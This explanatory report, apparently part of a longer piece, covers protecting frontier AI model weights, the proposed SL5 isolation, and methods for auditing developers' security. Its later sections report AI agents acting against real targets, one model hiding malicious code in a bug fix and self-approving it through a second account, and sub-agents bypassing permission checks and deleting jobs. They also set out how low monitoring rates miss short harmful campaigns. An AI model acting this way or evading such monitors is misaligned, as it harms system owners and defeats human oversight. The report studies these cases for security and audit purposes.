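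An attacker with an even chance of getting through each of SL5's eight layers of security would have about a 0.4% chance of getting through all of them, but only if the layers are independent. One corrupt administrator might be able to open several, and one compromised chip supplier could weaken every machine. This is why the draft asks for encryption devices from two suppliers and approval from two people.

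Under the draft's design, large transfers have to leave an enclave on drives, so a state might concentrate on stealing one. A drive that fits in a pocket can hold 2 terabytes. The data is encrypted, so the thief would also need the key, but a state that had recruited two trusted employees might get both. The objection is therefore much stronger against a company that relies on its own vetting than against one that can use a government's.

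### Would isolation slow research too much?

The restrictions would slow researchers' daily work. They could not connect a laptop to the weights to test an idea, and they would have to wait for new software and datasets to be screened. If these delays let a less careful competitor overtake a developer, the developer's security will no longer protect the most advanced model.

Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the slowdown by applying the strictest rules only inside the enclaves. A researcher, or a model doing research, could still try out unreviewed code elsewhere on the isolated network. This helps less with work that needs the weights, such as studying how a model represents information. Nobody yet knows how much SL5 would slow a laboratory, because no developer has reached it.

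Delaying security can also slow research. According to Business Today, OpenAI paused work in August to strengthen its controls, and Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that people could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new standard. A company that had already built secure environments would have had to stop less work.

The plan to activate SL5 only when needed is meant to avoid most of the daily inconvenience until a model justifies it. The developer would still have to pay for the building and the chip features years earlier, without knowing whether it will need them. That expense is reasonable if automated research arrives when the companies expect it. OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028, the start of the Task Force's target period, so there is little time to build if OpenAI is right.

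### If open-weight models are only months behind

Spending billions to protect the weights of the best closed models may seem hard to justify if open-weight models trail them by about a year or less. OpenAI said in its cyber security plan that the most advanced cyber capability is unlikely to stay with a few American companies for long.

But delaying a theft by even a few months can help. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, its developer can first give it to people who maintain important software. A thief who takes the weights on the first day can look for the same flaws while the maintainers are still fixing them. A six-month delay would give the maintainers time to fix flaws before the thief can use the model to find them.

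Automated research could make a short lead even more valuable. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* applies this argument to chip access, claiming that a gap of a few years is critical if powerful AI arrives soon. According to Transformer, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model but could get only 16,000. Stolen weights would let a developer in this position skip the training it lacks the chips for.

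A state with lasting access to a developer's systems can copy each new model as it appears and never fall behind. Free alternatives also do not protect a model's users against tampering.

The objection is strongest for models that can do little harm. A model that mostly writes advertisements, for example, would not justify building a windowless, shielded hall. The case for SL5 depends on the model having a dangerous capability that open-weight models don't yet have.

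### What governments could add

A company can examine its own network but cannot intercept a foreign agency's communications. An intelligence service might learn, for example, that another country has recruited someone at a firm that supplies cooling equipment to AI data centres. If the service warns the developers, they can keep that supplier's technicians out and inspect the equipment, which they might otherwise never check.

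OpenAI asked for this kind of cooperation in April 2026. Sasha Baker, its head of national security policy, said the company wanted to "plug into the structures that government already uses" for cyber defence, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026). OpenAI's plan also called for AI companies to cooperate more on new threats.

Vetting is the other large gap. A company can check an applicant's references and criminal record, but it has no right to see what its government knows about foreign spies. Thiergart and colleagues describe their five-level vetting system as the closest a private company can feasibly get to government clearance, and they leave open whether it is enough for SL5. They suggest that a government could help by awarding classified contracts, which would bring some staff into the official clearance system,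 by arranging to share information, or by creating new legal powers.

In April, senators sent identical letters to nine AI firms, with nine questions about their current security practices to answer by 20 May. The letters asked how each firm vets and monitors people with special access, how many Chinese citizens it employs, and how many of them can reach the model weights (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). They also asked whether the firms could prevent Chinese agents from stealing their models, and whether they have policies to notify the government of security threats (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

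The question about notification addresses a weakness, since a government can't warn other companies about an attack it has not heard of. A count of employees by nationality is less useful because it does not identify anyone who has taken a bribe or been threatened, which could happen to American citizens too. If companies responded by excluding Chinese researchers, they would lose skilled people and still need to watch everyone else.

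Government help would also have drawbacks for the companies. Officials would learn more about the companies' research, and a clearance system could delay hiring or reject employees without explanation. The government would need enough experts of its own. The head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST body that helped write the data centre draft, left in July after three months in the job, according to Transformer.

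## How the controls are assessed

Suppose an AI company says that two employees must approve every export of its model weights. A regulator or an insurer might want to know whether staff follow this rule, whether it covers every copy of the weights, and whether it would stop a thief. There are five common ways to find out, and they differ mainly in how much the assessor can see.

| Method | Who does it | What they see | What they could miss about the two-person rule |
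|---|---|---|---|
| Company statement | The developer | Whatever it chooses to examine | Exceptions it has not noticed or does not mention |
| Scoring of published documents | Researchers and non-profits | Public text | Whether anyone follows the rule |
| Certification | Accountants and certification bodies | Records and staff within an agreed scope | Copies of the weights outside that scope |
| Penetration tests and red teams | Hired attackers | Whatever they can reach or the company shows them | Routes they did not try |
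| Audit with confidential access | Independent specialists | Internal systems, records and staff | Deliberate deception by the company |

### Companies' own statements

A developer knows more about its security than anyone else, but it also decides what to reveal. The OECD's reporting scheme for the G7's Hiroshima code puts developers' own accounts of their security and data practices into a common format. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a public questionnaire about how they store model weights, limit access to them, fix vulnerabilities and detect insider threats. Its data questions cover quality, harmful bias, privacy and copyright, the concerns of the code's Action 11.

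Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several Japanese firms. The OECD publishes the answers but does not inspect anyone's systems, so its analysis can only compare what organisations say they do. A company can answer the question by saying that it limits access to its weights, regardless of how many people have access.

Anthropic gives more detail in its risk reports, which its scaling policy requires it to publish. The February 2026 report lists ten controls on model weights, some of them new since Anthropic's 2025 account of ASL-3. For example, staff with powerful cloud permissions must log in again every hour, and the systems reject sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, even if the person has a valid password. These statements are specific enough for an auditor to test.

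They also have gaps that a reader cannot fill. In February, Anthropic blacked out a note on only one of the ten controls, the two-person rule. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document on ai.rud.is, reports that the August version blacked out caveats on six controls without saying which. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but an outsider who reads that a second person approves access to the weights cannot tell whether the company knows of a way around it.

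### Scoring what companies publish

Two organisations have published ratings of AI companies, in addition to the one-off reviews by Wang and colleagues and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues. SaferAI, a French non-profit, gives companies a percentage for how they identify, measure, reduce and govern risks. In July 2025, no company scored above 35%. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of outside experts to give letter grades based on public documents and companies' answers to a survey. The highest grade in its December 2025 edition was a C+. Security is only one part of each overall rating, so neither rating specifically measures how well a company protects its model weights.

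Scoring requires few resources, and anyone can repeat it. It works well for detecting when a company has weakened a promise. However, scorers assess what companies write about their controls and don't test the systems themselves. A company can therefore gain marks for a detailed policy it has not yet implemented, and lose marks for keeping strong defences secret.

Public documents also tend to omit details that a careful reader would need, such as the exact conditions of a test and whether the company softened or withheld a bad result (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Scorers can also discourage candour if they count every admitted failure against the company, because a developer that finds and publishes its own mistakes could then score below one that never looked for any.

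### Certificates

Companies often show business customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines their controls against standard criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For Type 2, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. The international standard ISO 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security, and ISO 42001, published in 2023, does the same for how it manages AI. A body that certifies organisations against either standard interviews staff, checks a sample of records and returns each year.

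These assessors see evidence that the public does not, but they usually check only a sample of it. Suppose staff exported weights 2,000 times in a year, and 20 of those exports lacked the required second approver. An assessor who picked 25 exports at random would have about a 78% chance of seeing no violation. The sample would also miss any exports made by a route that the company does not log.

The company also has a large say in which systems are assessed, and a certificate for its customer service systems is little evidence that its research machines are secure. None of the three frameworks specifies what class of attacker the company must be able to stop. Under ISO 27001, an organisation assesses its own risks and chooses controls to match, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if only one of them could resist a criminal gang.

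In its February report, Anthropic said it had "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with all three frameworks, and had extended them to cover risks to weights. The extension matters because a general framework does not require controls such as a limit on how fast data can leave, so an assessor who checks only against the framework might never test that limit.

### Hired attackers

Penetration testers look for technical flaws in a system that they and the company have agreed on. A red team usually has more freedom. It might try to obtain a copy of the model weights by hacking, deceiving staff or walking into the building. If it succeeds, the company learns of a way past its controls, which it could not have learned from a certificate.

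Partial successes are harder to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI #192* that red teamers got into Anthropic's Slack, its staff messaging service, through flaws in other companies' software. His account is brief and gives no technical details. If it is right, the break-in would matter most for the secrecy of research methods, since staff discuss ideas in messages. It would not show that the team could have reached the weights.

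A failed test attack shows only that the testers could not get in with the time they had. For example, three testers working for two weeks put in six person-weeks. The criminal groups that RAND's SL3 is meant to stop have ten professionals and several months. In three months, they could put in about 130 person-weeks, more than twenty times as much. They can also bribe or threaten an employee, which testers cannot legally do.

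The most useful tests give the attackers inside knowledge. In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own models, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has fixed some of them, according to ai.rud.is.

AI models are now also used as test attackers. The UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times between 25 and 28 July 2026, using several models with internet access and without their usual safeguards. ai.rud.is reports that the models acted against real targets in ten of the runs, taking 19 actions in total. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, one model hid malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project, then used a second account it controlled to approve the change.

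One attacker with two accounts can satisfy any two-person rule if the software checks only that two accounts have approved. An assessor therefore has to find out how the company links each account to a person.

The tests can themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems because an outside firm's test environment was misconfigured. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs before anyone noticed. Anthropic found the problem through a large review of old records, which it began after OpenAI's own incident.

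Government testers also need permission to test models before release. In October, the UK's AI minister said that the UK AI Security Institute would keep its pre-release access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, after the White House had put that access on hold (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

### Judging an input safeguard

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against jailbreaks and other misuse. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they are good enough, plans how to keep testing them after release, and explains why all this is sufficient.

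A requirement must be specific enough to test, such as "a person without scientific training cannot get the model to guide them through making a nerve agent" rather than "the model resists misuse". The developer must also say how skilled this person is, how much time they have, and whether they can open a new account each time the company closes one. These details matter because the same classifier might pass a test against a curious student and fail one against an expert with automated tools.

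Testers can then measure how much effort a successful attack takes. This is often more informative than the share of attacks that fail, because a fixed set of old attacks is a poor measure of how a safeguard will hold up against someone who adapts, as Nasr and colleagues showed with twelve defences. If the first universal jailbreak takes a skilled team 40 hours, the developer can ask whether its account checks would detect that team sooner. Testers also need to count the harmless requests that the safeguard refuses. Anthropic's first prototype resisted determined attackers, but it refused 44% of ordinary traffic.

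A well-tested classifier offers no protection when it is switched off. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology content for all the outside workers who rate the models' answers. These workers, about 50,000 people vetted only by their employers, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to alert them.

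Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it still had. Excluding authorised tests, the search flagged 62, and the company found no worrying misuse among them. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* points out that the company's February report had missed the gap and rated the risk from known biological and chemical weapons as "very low". Anthropic corrected the rating to "low" in August. Finding the gap required checking whether every route to the model passed through the classifiers. Testing the classifiers for longer would not have revealed it.

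Anthropic also uses an economic argument to assess the risk from prompt injection. Some of its agents can run without the biology classifiers, and an attacker might hijack one with planted instructions. The company thinks this is very unlikely to help anyone make a weapon, partly because a reliable way to hijack agents would already be valuable to people who want free computing power, and no large hijacking operation has come to light. That is reasonable evidence that hijacking agents at scale is not easy, but weaker evidence against an attacker who needs only one agent and has no reason to reveal the method.

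### Why outsiders seldom examine training data

Outsiders can test a deployed safeguard by sending it prompts, but they cannot test a data filter without access to the data or to a model trained on it. Developers rarely give that access because the dataset is commercially valuable, may contain personal information, and could provide evidence for a copyright lawsuit. The documents a filter removed would be even more sensitive.

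The size of the datasets is another obstacle, because even a large random sample would probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents. An auditor would have to examine the developer's process instead of the documents. For the imaginary dataset of virology papers, home addresses and novels, the auditor could write 100 disguised test papers, half of them dangerous, and have the developer run them through its filter. The developer would return only the results, so the auditor would learn how many dangerous papers the filter catches without seeing the dataset.

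Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for material that is too sensitive to share. A few auditors could read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and give the auditors a summary. If the company supplied the AI system, the auditors would have to check that too.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion based on very different amounts of evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. RAND's scale, by contrast, measures the strength of a company's security. A thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's security is poor.

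| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly the properties of particular systems, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | The best of current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
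| AAL-3 | Risks across the company, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

An AAL-1 auditor checking the two-person rule might read the policy and watch a demonstration. At AAL-2, the auditor could interview engineers, read the access records, and ask which machines the rule does not cover. To reach AAL-4, the auditor would have to rule out a secret, unrecorded copy of the weights. Nobody yet has a practical way to do that in a company with tens of thousands of chips.

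The proposal covers the whole organisation, including models that only employees use. It also calls for audit findings to expire. For example, an auditor might state that a conclusion holds only while the company stores its weights at two sites, so opening a third site would void it. This addresses a weakness of annual audits such as the one in Illinois, because a company can change its systems soon after the auditor leaves.

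An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, and the company can look for a more agreeable auditor next year. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. They also propose an official body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, which would gain business if audits became common. Their argument about confidential evidence doesn't depend on these interests, but their view that the auditing industry can grow quickly without losing quality deserves more caution.

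Some voluntary reviewers already have this kind of access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February report and found that the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. The criticism concerned automated research, not security, but it shows that an outside reviewer can challenge a company's reasoning as well as its facts.

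Nobody outside Anthropic reviewed the August report in this way before publication. According to Mowshowitz, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review but did not, and he thinks it should next time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude. A model may well spot weak arguments, and Claude raised some concerns, but it is not an independent reviewer because Anthropic makes it.

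### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

The August report is the most detailed public account of how one developer monitors its models internally. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of such reports but credits Anthropic with disclosing alarming things it did not have to.

In February, a supervising model checked at least 10% of the code edits and commands that Claude made for most employees. In a test on 187 invented attacks, it caught 91%. When the supervisor checks an action, it also reads everything earlier in the session. If it picks one action in ten at random, a harmful action followed by 20 others has about an 89% chance of being read and roughly an 81% chance of being caught. A harmful action at the end of the session has about a 9% chance of being caught.

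By August, Anthropic had more monitors and different rates for different kinds of use. The table gives the figures that ai.rud.is reports.

| Internal use | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from common agent software | The answer | All |
| Other answers with extended reasoning that involve tools | The answer | 5% |
| Important actions by common coding agents | The prompt and answer | 25% |
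| Other use of models with tools | The prompt and answer | 0.2% |
| Everything else | The prompt and answer | 0.02%, inconsistently |

If the monitor reads 0.2% of requests and picks them independently, it has an 18% chance of reading at least one of an agent's requests when the agent makes 100, and about an 86% chance when it makes 1,000. Monitoring at low rates can therefore catch long campaigns but will usually miss short ones. According to ai.rud.is, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating for misalignment occurred in the kind of traffic that Anthropic checked at 0.2%.

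Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised that rating from "very low" to "low". The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but made the change as a precaution. It had no separate rating for cyberattacks because its policy has no threshold for them.

In one incident that involved no attacker, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Anthropic did not log this employee's AI use. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete only its own work, but cannot confirm this without logs. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked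 the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover every employee.

In another incident, contractors used a flaw in a data-labelling platform to get a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks in April. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about the breach. The Next Web reports that the company learned of it from an outside tip, so the quick response is better evidence of its ability to contain a breach than to detect one.

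### The case for internal audit

An annual visit from an outside auditor might have missed both the disabled classifiers and the unlogged agent. An internal audit team works all year, independently of the managers whose work it checks, and reports to the board. Banks and other large companies commonly have one. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, argued in 2023 that AI developers need one too, because a board that hears about risks only from senior managers may get incomplete information.

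Each month, such a team could send a harmless test prompt through every route to the model, using a prompt that should set off the biology classifier, and check that the software blocks and records it. That test would have revealed the disabled classifiers on the contractors' platform in the first month. The team could also keep a list of employees and machines that the monitoring does not cover, and make someone justify each exception to the board.

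Internal auditors work for the company, and their reports are usually confidential. A board that wants to release a model quickly can ignore their findings. Internal auditors are better placed than outside auditors to find a forgotten setting, but less able to tell the public if the board has known about the problem for months.

### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale. Reuters said in a story carried by Daily Sabah that it could not verify the report and had received no immediate comment from either company.

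*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the US National Security Council and has examined how both companies protect themselves, as saying that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Rosen thinks the companies would have to isolate their systems, tighten control of suppliers and restrict what employees can see, all of which could slow their research. Mehta also quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, who said that the laboratories "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

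In reply, Anthropic said that stopping advanced state-backed attackers would take more investment and cooperation between government and industry. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI said model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. Neither company named a level in its reply.

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had carried them out without access to its internal systems. Other coverage of the story does not confirm this. If RAND did lack access, its assessors might have missed strong controls that Anthropic keeps secret and overestimated controls that have undisclosed exceptions.

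A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal groups and insiders, but a company just below it may not. News reports saying that both companies can stop criminals but not states therefore go beyond what the lower rating supports.

The part about states adds little about Anthropic that the company had not already published. In its August report, Anthropic again excluded state attackers using new methods from the threats its protections should stop, and said that no leading developer met the standard of stopping them. Anthropic can assess its own protections, but it has no more access to its competitors' systems than other outsiders do.

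Anthropic's description of insiders also supports a rating below SL3. Anthropic does not claim to stop "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined in February as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. This definition includes an engineer with no special skills who can request access, and RAND expects SL3 to protect against such a person.

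The rating is more informative about OpenAI, because the company's August conditions for Astra did not specify which attackers the stronger protection for weights should stop. But the date of the assessment and the systems it covered are not public. OpenAI was rebuilding many of its environments that summer, so a review from June might not describe the company in December. A single level can also hide large differences between sites, which matter because a thief needs only the least protected copy.

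There is no official process for awarding these levels, so two competent assessors could disagree about a company that has all but one of the SL3 measures. The rating is an expert opinion about how well the company would resist a class of attacker. It is not evidence of whether anyone has stolen the weights.

Anthropic expects its model weights to become harder to protect. As it rents computing power from more providers, it has more places to defend, some with less mature security. Attackers will also have better AI tools. And as the company makes distillation and account fraud harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

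On the day the ratings appeared, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to assess the models and their safeguards. With that access, an evaluator could check the record of each export of model weights against the list of people who approved it.
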